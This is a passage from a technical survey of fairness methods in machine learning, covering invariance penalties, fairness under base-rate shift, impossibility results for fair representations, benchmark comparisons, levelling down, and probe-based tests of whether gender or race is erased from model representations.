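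The loss of accuracy again depends on whether the ratings are accurate. Suppose the men and women in the example perform equally well and deserve 64, but managers take 4 points off the women's ratings. Predicting 64 for men and 60 for women matches the ratings better than predicting 62 for everyone. But the fair prediction of 62 is closer to actual performance, with an average squared error of 4, compared with 8 for the ordinary predictions (0 for men and 16 for women). It still removes only half of the women's penalty, and it takes 2 points off the men's predictions.

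A simple way to correct an existing model, suggested by the formula, is to run it on the actual and counterfactual inputs and average the two outputs. Zuo and colleagues had averaged the inputs instead. In simulations that gave every method the true background factors and counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues found that averaging the outputs had the lowest error of the fair methods. Under the two assumptions, the weighted average equals E[Y | U], which is also the best prediction from U alone, so this advantage must come from how well the models fitted the data.

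In practice, counterfactuals have to be estimated. If each estimated input is within ε of the true one, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit change in the input, then the average difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is at most Lε. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and real data cannot show whether it is.

### When invariance makes predictions more accurate

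A model can become much less accurate if it relies on an association that later changes. Suppose a firm predicts from résumés whether applicants have a skill, and half of them do. In the training data, 80% of skilled applicants are men and 80% of unskilled applicants are women, because of how the firm selected its records. Each résumé reveals the applicant's gender and includes a test result that is correct 75% of the time for both men and women. The most accurate model for this data predicts that all men have the skill and all women lack it, whatever their test results.

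| Share of cases where "man" goes with "skilled" and "woman" with "unskilled" | Accuracy using gender | Accuracy using the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training data) | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% |

Invariance costs 5 points on the training data but gains 25 points if gender and skill become unrelated, and 55 if the association reverses.

Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues generalises this example. It concerns populations that share a causal graph and the same overall share of each label, and differ only in how confounding or selection links A and Y. The theorem states that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or log loss in training is also the best invariant predictor in the new population. It holds in any of three situations:

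- The label affects the inputs.
- The inputs affect the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The inputs affect the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and X₀ (the part of the input that A does not affect) and the confounder make separate, additive contributions to Y.

The proof is short when the label affects the inputs. An invariant predictor can use only X₀, so the best one is the average of Y given X₀. By Bayes' rule, this average depends on how common each label is and how X₀ is distributed among people with each label. The theorem assumes that the share of each label stays the same, and the distribution of X₀ within each label also stays the same because, once Y is known, X₀ is independent of the confounder and of selection. When the inputs affect the label, additivity prevents the effect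 of X₀ on Y from depending on the confounder and so differing between populations.

Theorem 4.2 compares the invariant predictor only with other invariant predictors. Theorem 4.4 compares it with all predictors on their worst-case error across populations that meet these conditions. The invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error if the association is purely spurious and each value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. In that case, a predictor that gains accuracy from the association in one population loses accuracy in another where selection has reversed it.

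The invariant predictor may not be the most accurate when the association is not purely spurious. Suppose a disease causes a symptom only in women, and the symptom is the only input. In every population, anyone with the symptom has the disease. But the symptom would disappear if the patient's sex were different, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it and assign everyone the same average risk.

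These theorems apply to counterfactually invariant predictors, while a penalty enforces only a condition that such predictors must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues still got encouraging results when they tested penalties on product reviews, with sentiment as the attribute. When the association between sentiment and the label reversed, ordinary training could do worse than chance. Penalties that matched the causal structure made accuracy more stable, but lowered it somewhat on data like the training data.

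### What survives a change in base rates

Veitch and colleagues assume that the overall share of positive labels stays the same, which fails if a disease becomes more common. Accuracy may then change, but class-conditional invariance still holds if the distribution of X among people with a given group and label stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) make this assumption in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, while letting each group's base rate change.

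Z is a fixed function of X, so representations that matched across groups within each label before the change still match afterwards, and equalized odds continues to hold.

Demographic parity generally does not survive, because a group's acceptance rate is f + (t − f)p, where t and f are its true and false positive rates. Consider a model that accepts 45% of each group, with t = 75% and f = 0% in Group 1, and t = 100% and f = 21% in Group 2. If Group 2's base rate rises from 30% to 50%, the model will accept 61% of Group 2 but still 45% of Group 1. Parity can hold both before and after a change only if

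(t₀ − f₀) × (change in p₀) = (t₁ − f₁) × (change in p₁).

This requires either a coincidence or a model that cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. Asiaee and Aryan also say that parity still holds when both base rates change by the same proportion, but their formula contradicts this. If both base rates rise by a tenth, to 66% and 33%, the model accepts 49.5% of Group 1 and 47.4% of Group 2.

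Parikh and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained models on data with equal base rates and then removed 75% of the positive cases from one group in the test data. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance, while the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional invariance.

Even when error rates stay the same, the share of accepted people who are qualified can change with the base rate. In the example with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, raising Group 2's base rate from 30% to 50% would raise that share from 63% to 80%.

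The assumption can also fail without anyone noticing. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a base rate might change because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that suit one group better. But the new criteria would probably count milder cases as sick, so sick patients' scans would look different on average and the proof would no longer apply.

### Representations for any later task

Many developers want a representation that others can safely use for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every such task. They require the guarantee to hold even for malicious users, so every classifier anyone could build on Z must be fair.

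A representation that permits any useful decision cannot guarantee demographic parity for every possible set of applicants. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. If only those people apply, it accepts all of one group and none of the other.

Real applicant pools are rarely so extreme. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, when the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. Parity can fail if the people the branch attracts from each group differ from those in the training data. The change in group sizes alone would not affect it, because parity compares the groups' acceptance rates. If the share of each group that falls into any possible category differs from the training data by at most 5 percentage points, the parity gap can grow by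 at most 10 points.

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the label as well as the population. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks for the same people, such as predicting who would be good at sales and who would be good at accounting. Suppose Z allows perfect predictions for both, and every classifier built on Z satisfies equalized odds for both. The perfect sales predictor must then satisfy equalized odds for the accounting task:

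- Among good accountants, the ratio of good to bad salespeople is the same in both groups.
- Among bad accountants, that ratio is also the same in both groups.

Swapping the tasks gives two more equal ratios. Together with the earlier ratios, these fix the proportions of all four combinations of skills, so both groups must have the same proportions and the same base rate for each task. If either task has unequal base rates, no such representation exists. The theorem does not hold for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will default, an exception that Lechner and colleagues do not state.

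Papers that report success usually avoid these results by assuming more. Lechner and colleagues point out that the designer normally has data from the population on which the representation will be judged, and the labels if the criterion needs them. Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so within a fixed population a guarantee can cover every task. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), for instance, gives an upper bound on the parity gap of any decision based on Z, in terms of how accurately the best classifier can recover A from Z. *Fair Representation* (2021) argues that, even for unknown tasks, a suitable representation can satisfy seven group criteria exactly where the known conflicts between them allow it, and approximately elsewhere.

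A guarantee for Z can also fail when a user adds other data. Lechner and colleagues proved that two sets of features can each guarantee perfect fairness for every classifier, yet allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined. The employer's test with two versions shows how this can happen for demographic parity. Neither the result nor the version alone carries any information about gender, but a person who knows both can work out every applicant's gender.

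Standard evaluations can miss these problems. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, found that many recent papers test a representation mainly on the task used to train it. This rewards methods that keep only the features relevant to that task, even though a reusable representation is meant to support other tasks.

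## Benchmark experiments with invariance penalties

Researchers test a penalty by training the same model on the same data with and without it, then comparing accuracy and the gaps between groups. In early experiments on text, penalties could make a model much less sensitive to particular words with little loss of accuracy. Results for gender and race have been more mixed, and depend on the base rates, the strength of the penalty and the threshold for a positive prediction.

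### Toxic comments and product reviews

Garg and colleagues trained a neural network on Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then swapped identity words in short non-toxic comments from another forum and measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity. They used 35 identity words in training and held back another 12 to test whether the effect would carry over to words not used in training.

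| Method | Average change, training words | Average change, new words | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness (one token for all identity words) | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Adding swapped comments to the data | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

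Logit pairing penalises differences between a model's outputs for the original and swapped comments. It almost eliminated these differences for words used in training but reduced them by only a sixth for new words. A developer who relies on this method therefore needs a fairly complete list of words to swap.

On Wikipedia comments, which contain fewer identity words, every method had an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964. But among comments that contained identity words, the methods that most reduced changes in the model's answer when those words were swapped also missed more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model classified correctly and the strongest logit-pairing model missed, and 20 where the reverse was true. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word should have changed the answer in 27 of the 83, as with an insult aimed at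 one group.

They applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, hoping to protect such cases, but this made little difference. The average change on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned to represent all the identity words in nearly the same way and could no longer distinguish them in any comment. The words included terms for race and religion, but they described groups mentioned in a comment, not the person the model was judging.

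In their first experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict reviewers' ratings from reviews of clothes. The attribute was an artificial mark that they attached to the words "the" and "a"; none of their experiments tested gender or race. The mark agreed with the rating in only 30% of the training reviews, so a model could gain accuracy by using it. Because the researchers had added the marks themselves, they could produce an exact counterfactual for every review.

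The rating affects the text, so the class-conditional penalty matches the causal structure. Changing the mark flipped 1.4% of predictions with that penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to make the model stable also made it much less accurate.

The second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute. When the task was to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", which affects the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did. When the task was to predict helpful votes, which the text affects, only the marginal penalty worked. The swaps changed only adjectives from fixed lists, so they tested a small part of how sentiment affects a review.

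In a third experiment, the model predicted whether the second sentence in a pair contradicted the first. The attribute was the presence of negation words such as "not", which were much more common in the contradictory pairs. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the combination of attribute and label where it was lowest, while the marginal penalty did not. But when the class-conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer.

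### Seven tasks with altered base rates

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance with sex or race as the attribute. Three of their five tabular datasets use sex: Adult (high income), the Dutch census (high-level occupation) and Taiwan credit (missing next month's payment). The other two use race. COMPAS covers reoffending by Black and white defendants. Communities and Crime compares places with larger and smaller Black populations, so its results don't directly show how a model treats individuals.

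They trained models at the natural base rates, at equal base rates, and after removing 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. They used seven penalty strengths, two network sizes, two sets of inputs and three random seeds, for a total of 1,800 runs. In another 60 runs, they trained models to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. For these, they compared the data at its natural base rates with a version that left out half of the positive images of women.

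The table shows results after removing 50% of positive cases, using the normalizing flows described earlier at their strongest setting. Each cell gives the figures for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

| Task | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
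| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

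The conflict is clearest on the Dutch census, where marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap but greatly increased the equalized odds gap and lowered AUROC by 0.19. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by only 0.01 but left most of the parity gap. In all the tabular runs, the sum of the two groups' error rates never fell below the theoretical lower bound for demographic parity.

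In experiments by Parikh and colleagues, marginal invariance increased the equalized odds gap on four tasks but reduced it on the other three (COMPAS, edema and cardiomegaly). On the X-rays, it roughly halved the gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. These results only partly support their conclusion that invariance is "neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness" and that removing demographic information can create new bias.

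Class-conditional invariance had the smallest equalized odds gap on six tasks. The exception was Communities and Crime, a small dataset where the gap varied too much between seeds (mean 0.28, standard deviation 0.16) to show which method had the smallest gap.

### Why marginal invariance sometimes helped

A model with equal error rates in both groups cannot have a parity gap larger than the difference in base rates. In the edema test data, 21% of women's images and 31% of men's were positive, a difference of about 0.10, but ordinary training gave a parity gap of 0.15. The difference in base rates therefore cannot account for the whole gap, and a marginal penalty can remove the excess.

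As the penalty gets stronger, it also removes the difference that the base rates do justify. The equalized odds gap for edema therefore fell at first and then rose again:

| Penalty and weight | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUROC for recovering sex from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.978 |
| Marginal, 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.693 |
| Marginal, 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.631 |
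| Marginal, 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.623 |
| Class-conditional, 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.613 |
| Class-conditional, 0.95 | 0.834 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.596 |

With a weight of 0.50, the marginal penalty did about as well on equalized odds as the best class-conditional one (0.019 against 0.016). For cardiomegaly it did slightly better (0.010 against 0.014). Parikh and colleagues claim that there is no reason to prefer marginal invariance, though they acknowledge that weaker penalties gave a better balance. These results weaken their claim, but the differences are too small to rank the two methods. A developer would still need labelled data to find the right strength, because the marginal penalty itself doesn't show when to stop increasing the weight.

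On the Dutch census, the parity gap was 0.30 with ordinary training and 0.27 with class-conditional invariance. Almost all of the gap therefore reflected the base rates, so there was little excess to remove and a strong marginal penalty could only do harm. Adult fits this explanation less well. The model with ordinary training had a large excess, but strong marginal invariance still increased the equalized odds gap. The Adult inputs include each person's role in the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so sex is unusually easy to infer.

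These base rates are also partly artificial. Removing positive cases at random leaves cases much like those removed. In real data, a group with a lower recorded base rate may have milder cases or may have been diagnosed less often, and either would change the effect of invariance.

### Thresholds, calibration and inconsistent figures

The results also depend on the developer's choice of threshold. The first table uses the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance reduced the equalized odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets, which nearly reverses the result in the first table.

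| Dataset | Ordinary training, threshold 0.5 | Marginal invariance, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Dutch census | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.14 | 0.05 |

This result is less of a success than it looks because, as Parikh and colleagues explain, the marginal model made few positive predictions at this threshold on Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS. A model that rejects nearly everyone has small gaps of every kind. The marginal model's accuracy on Adult was 78%, about what predicting a low income for everyone would achieve. The explanation doesn't cover Communities and Crime, where Parikh and colleagues say marginal invariance did harm at both thresholds, although their own figures show the gap falling from 0.27 to 0.19.

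The results for class-conditional invariance have a more serious inconsistency. The paper reports an average equalized odds gap of 0.08 on Adult, but the individual runs it lists for what it describes as the same condition have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. The listed runs also have larger gaps than the reported averages on the Dutch census (0.06 to 0.07, against 0.03), Taiwan credit (0.07 to 0.08, against 0.01) and COMPAS (0.12, against 0.04). The runs for ordinary training and marginal invariance match their averages.

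The listed class-conditional runs probably come from a weaker setting, because a probe (a separate classifier trained to recover the attribute) could identify sex more accurately in those runs than in the averages. Among people with the same label in Adult, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the listed runs and 0.55 in the averages. If the listed runs were correct, class-conditional invariance would have done worse than ordinary training on Adult and the Dutch census. The X-ray results don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence for class-conditional invariance.

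Even for edema, the penalties made the average risk estimates less accurate. Ordinary training estimated the average risk almost exactly for women and about 1 percentage point too low for men. With the strongest class-conditional penalty, the estimates were 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. With the strongest marginal penalty, they were 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. The ranking of patients hardly changed, but a doctor who read these scores as probabilities would, on average, overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men.

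### Information that remains after training

None of the flows achieved exact invariance. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information. The methods in those studies may have failed to remove it and only discouraged the model from relying on it too heavily.

The experiments with adversarial training fit this explanation. A probe could still recover sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the equalized odds gaps were only 0.03 for edema and 0.04 for cardiomegaly. Giving the adversary the true label as well, which should favour equalized odds, produced larger gaps of 0.07 and 0.08. Because neither adversary removed much information about sex, these results provide little evidence about the effects of actual invariance.

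Residual information explains the flows' results less well. When the weight of the marginal penalty rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the probe's AUROC for edema barely changed (0.631 to 0.623), but the parity gap in yes-or-no predictions almost disappeared and the equalized odds gap more than doubled. The amount of information a probe finds in Z is therefore a poor guide to how the predictor uses it. The modest difference in base rates better explains why, with parity almost reached, the equalized odds gap was still half that of ordinary training.

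Parikh and colleagues also tested 51 configurations of many methods on edema, with a single random seed. After LEACE, the linear edit described earlier, nonlinear probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.96, using information that linear probes missed. Another method, Obliviator, reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Methods that released only a single score, in which sex is much easier to hide than in a reusable representation, also kept sex close to chance, with an AUROC for edema of about 0.83.

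### Comparisons across many methods

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares training penalties under identical conditions, because differences in data preparation had made earlier papers hard to compare. Published accuracies on the Adult dataset alone differed by as much as 17 percentage points. *FFB* reports 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image datasets, plus some tests on text.

The best balance of accuracy and fairness came from penalising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the unconditional version of the kernel measure used in CIP. This penalty did especially well on tabular data but less well on images. Increasing the penalty weight generally reduced the gaps between groups for every method except adversarial debiasing, whose results varied with no clear relation to the weight. On tables and images, the fairness measures also fluctuated much more during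 training than accuracy did, so when training stops can affect how fair the model seems.

Han and colleagues also checked whether ordinary models were unfair on these datasets. They trained each model ten times with different data splits and seeds. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women was 16.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records, the equalized odds gap was 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. A method tested on one split of the German data could therefore appear to remove a bias that is absent in another split. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset and several others to assess fairness.

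All these benchmarks treat the recorded labels as correct, although discrimination may have affected the reoffending records in COMPAS and the incomes in Adult. Han and colleagues used several measures of predictive performance to reduce this problem, but all of them rely on the same labels.

Two comparisons suggest that training penalties remain useful but limited. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic tables generated with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the original data. Methods that act during training kept most of the accuracy but had modest and inconsistent effects on fairness. Changing the data before training or the predictions afterwards corrected more of the bias. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional methods consistently outperformed language models steered towards fairness with prompts and examples.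 It also found that test sets with artificially balanced groups and labels can make a method look fairer than it is.

### Levelling down

The gap between two groups can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose a screening test finds 90 of 100 sick men and 80 of 100 sick women. A developer can equalise these rates by finding ten more women or by missing ten more men. If finding the women adds 40 false alarms and missing the men removes five, the first option adds 30 errors overall and the second adds five. A program designed to equalise the rates and otherwise maximise accuracy will therefore miss ten more men, although no woman benefits.

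This is known as *levelling down*. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it is often the way to satisfy a group criterion with the least loss of accuracy. They give two exceptions: when the search for the best model fails, and when the model is too inflexible to treat the groups differently.

In the first experiments, on image classifiers, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that fairness methods reduced performance for every group, most of all for the group that had been doing best. Maheshwari and colleagues later found that fairness methods that addressed several attributes at once harmed the best-off group in image and language tasks without helping the worst-off.

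Results were different on tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks, running each combination 20 times. In the 32 tasks with a single attribute, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 of 256 comparisons and fell in 11. The advantaged group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. Chen and colleagues call this zero-sum because one group's gain came with the other's loss. The table gives average rates for three of the methods. A positive prediction is always the favourable outcome.

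| Method | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group | False positive rate, advantaged group | False positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.4% | 60.5% | 33.4% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.4% | 64.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% |
| Reweighting the training data | 64.6% | 66.1% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Adjusting predictions for equalized odds | 66.0% | 63.1% | 32.3% | 28.7% |

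Adversarial debiasing, the only invariance penalty in the table, shifted about five points of true positive rate from one group to the other. These figures are averages over 32 very different tasks, so they can hide failures. In 4 of the tasks, adversarial debiasing significantly reduced the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. A quarter of the tasks used the German credit data, which Han and colleagues had found too unstable.

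The contrast with image classifiers may be partly due to measurement. A more generous threshold raises a group's true positive rate even if the model gets no better at telling qualified people from unqualified ones. Adjusting predictions for equalized odds raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 2.6 points and its false positive rate by 5.8 points. Whether this benefits the group depends on the decision. An unqualified applicant may be glad to get a job interview, but a loan may leave a borrower who can't repay it worse off.

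Chen and colleagues also tried applying the most effective of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains without reducing the other group's rates, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The share of people with a favourable prediction rose by one percentage point on average, so the approach would not work where the number of favourable decisions is fixed, as when filling a set number of jobs. It also requires the organisation to know each person's group and treat them differently because of it.

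## Tests of whether the attribute is really gone

To test whether a representation Z still contains gender or race, a researcher freezes the encoder, computes Z for a set of people, trains a new probe to predict the attribute from Z, and measures the probe's accuracy on people left out of its training. Chance accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, which is 50% when the two groups are the same size.

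If the groups are equally large, a probe's accuracy, like an adversary's, can't exceed (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest demographic parity gap that any predictor can produce from Z. A probe accuracy of 56% therefore means that some predictor built on Z has a demographic parity gap of at least 12 percentage points. It doesn't determine the gap in the predictor the developer actually uses.

An accuracy of 56% may also be luck if the test set is small. The standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 test cases, so guessing would often do as well, but only half a point with 10,000.

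When the attribute and the label are correlated, a probe can beat chance using only what Z reveals about the label, so chance is the wrong benchmark. If 60% of one group and 30% of an equally large group are qualified, someone who knows only whether a person is qualified can guess that person's group correctly 65% of the time. Any Z that predicts the label perfectly allows at least this accuracy, even if it contains no other information about the group. To test for other information, the researcher can train and test the probe on data where every combination of group and label is equally common.

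### Race, gender and age in tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to recover the author's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, so the method seemed to work. To test this, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

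| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Chance was 50% in every row, and each test used about 10,000 tweets. On sentiment and race, the probe was even more accurate (59.7%) on tweets not used in the adversarial training. One possible reason the probe did better than the adversary is that it trains on a fixed encoder, while the adversary has to keep adjusting to a changing one.

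Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on sentiment and race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attributes completely.

The race labels make this a hard case because a model assigned them using each tweet's words and its author's location, which made race unusually easy to recover from text. The gender and age labels covered only 436 users, so those results are less certain than one would expect from the number of tweets.

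### Gender in "debiased" word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". They set this to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained embeddings that concentrated gender in the last number of each list, which users could then drop.

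Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender in the original embeddings and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups without gender labels. After debiasing, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before. A nonlinear probe trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others was 88.9% accurate for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

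Debiasing changed how close words were to "he" and "she" but barely changed how close they were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The first method therefore failed even as linear erasure. An algorithm that forms two clusters by assigning each word to the nearer centre produces a flat boundary between them, so a linear rule can separate these words with 92.5% accuracy. LEACE is designed to remove this kind of difference by making the groups' means equal.

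These labels describe stereotypes about words, not the gender of any person. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn from such stereotypical words to favour men, but they did not test one.

### Automated searches for a better probe

A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find, and many papers try only a few. Cerrato and colleagues instead used automated machine learning, which searches over ways to prepare the data, types of model and settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets, with gender, race or age as the attribute:

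1. They split each dataset 15 times and, for each split, tried 100 combinations of settings to find the most accurate model without a penalty.
2. They retrained the model at penalty weights from γ = 0 to γ = 1.
3. They froze each trained model and used its second-to-last layer as Z.
4. They ran an automated search for the best probe and tested it on held-out people.

The methods achieved a similar balance between accuracy and demographic parity, but differed greatly in how much information about the attribute they left in Z. The comparison took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated fits.

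| Type of representation | Methods | Result of the automated probes |
|---|---|---|
| Includes random noise | BinaryMI, Variational Fair Autoencoder, ICVAE | Close to chance at high penalty weights |
| Rounded, without noise | DetBinaryMI | Close to chance at high penalty weights |
| Neither noise nor rounding | Gradient-reversal adversary, a normalizing flow, an MMD penalty, prototypes | Well above chance at many or all weights |

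BinaryMI represents each person with randomly drawn zeros and ones. DetBinaryMI omits the random draw but keeps the rounding, so its success suggests that randomness is not necessary.

On COMPAS, the adversarial method achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, but the probes could still recover ethnicity from its representation. Its decisions could look fair even though the representation was unsafe to share. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can hide this problem, because when the protected attribute is correlated with the outcome, a classifier that predicts the outcome poorly also tends to have a smaller gap between groups.

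They had expected the pattern in the table because of their theorem that a deterministic, one-to-one network preserves all information about the attribute. The proof starts from

I(Z; A) = H(Z) + H(A) − H(Z, A),

where H(Z, A) is the uncertainty about Z and A together. A one-to-one network only relabels the inputs, which leaves the uncertainty unchanged. So H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, A) = H(X, A), and therefore I(Z; A) = I(X; A).

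The exceptions to the theorem (noise, rounding and ReLU activations) can give people with different inputs the same Z. Even ordinary computer precision can do this. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, never reaches 1 in theory, but in standard double precision a computer returns exactly 1 for both 40 and 50.

An exception makes removal possible but does not ensure it. For example, two ReLU units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) together preserve x exactly. When Cerrato and colleagues gave the adversarial method ReLU activations, it still did not consistently remove the attribute. Training is also difficult when the data contain a finite number of distinct inputs. The mutual information then changes only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same representation, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and the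 gradient does not indicate how to reduce it.

The results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that it explains the failures. Every method ran at finite precision, so the theorem did not strictly apply to any of them. The researchers also chose the settings with the penalty switched off, which may have suited some methods better than others. At γ = 1 the task loss has no weight, so a method can pass the test with a Z that is useless for the task.

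The result for prototypes may depend on the software. The original method appears to assign each person to a prototype at random, but the version tested returned continuous numbers and always gave the same output for the same input.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Nonlinear probes can often recover an attribute after linear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. It criticises some earlier methods because they learn invertible functions that become only "nearly non-invertible" during training, whereas erasure requires a non-invertible function.

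In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested erasure on biographies labelled by profession and gender, and on tweets labelled by race. For each test, they trained several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. After erasure by the best of the earlier methods, the probes still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the earlier methods map Z into a kernel's feature space and erase linearly there, which protects only against probes that are linear in that space.

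Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders. Each one reduces dependence on the attribute, measured with HSIC, while trying to preserve information about the task. It brought the probes close to chance, but the loss of task accuracy depended on the language model. With representations from DeepSeek and access to the profession labels, full erasure lowered profession accuracy only mildly. With BERT, an older and smaller model, the loss was larger. They conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. But differences in base rates still set a minimum loss, whatever the model.

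Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder that turns X into Z and, like the variational fair autoencoder, a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and A. They minimise

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z, A).

If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | A).

This means Z keeps everything in X except the attribute. The proof assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the attribute, which would be false if, for example, women were more common among nurses than among surgeons. The proof also describes an ideal result that training may not reach.

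On the biographies, with BERT representations, the method reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56%, close to chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when it used the profession labels and 56% when it did not. With LLaMA, Simai and colleagues report 81% profession accuracy, but gender probes were about 63% accurate, so more information about gender remained than with BERT.

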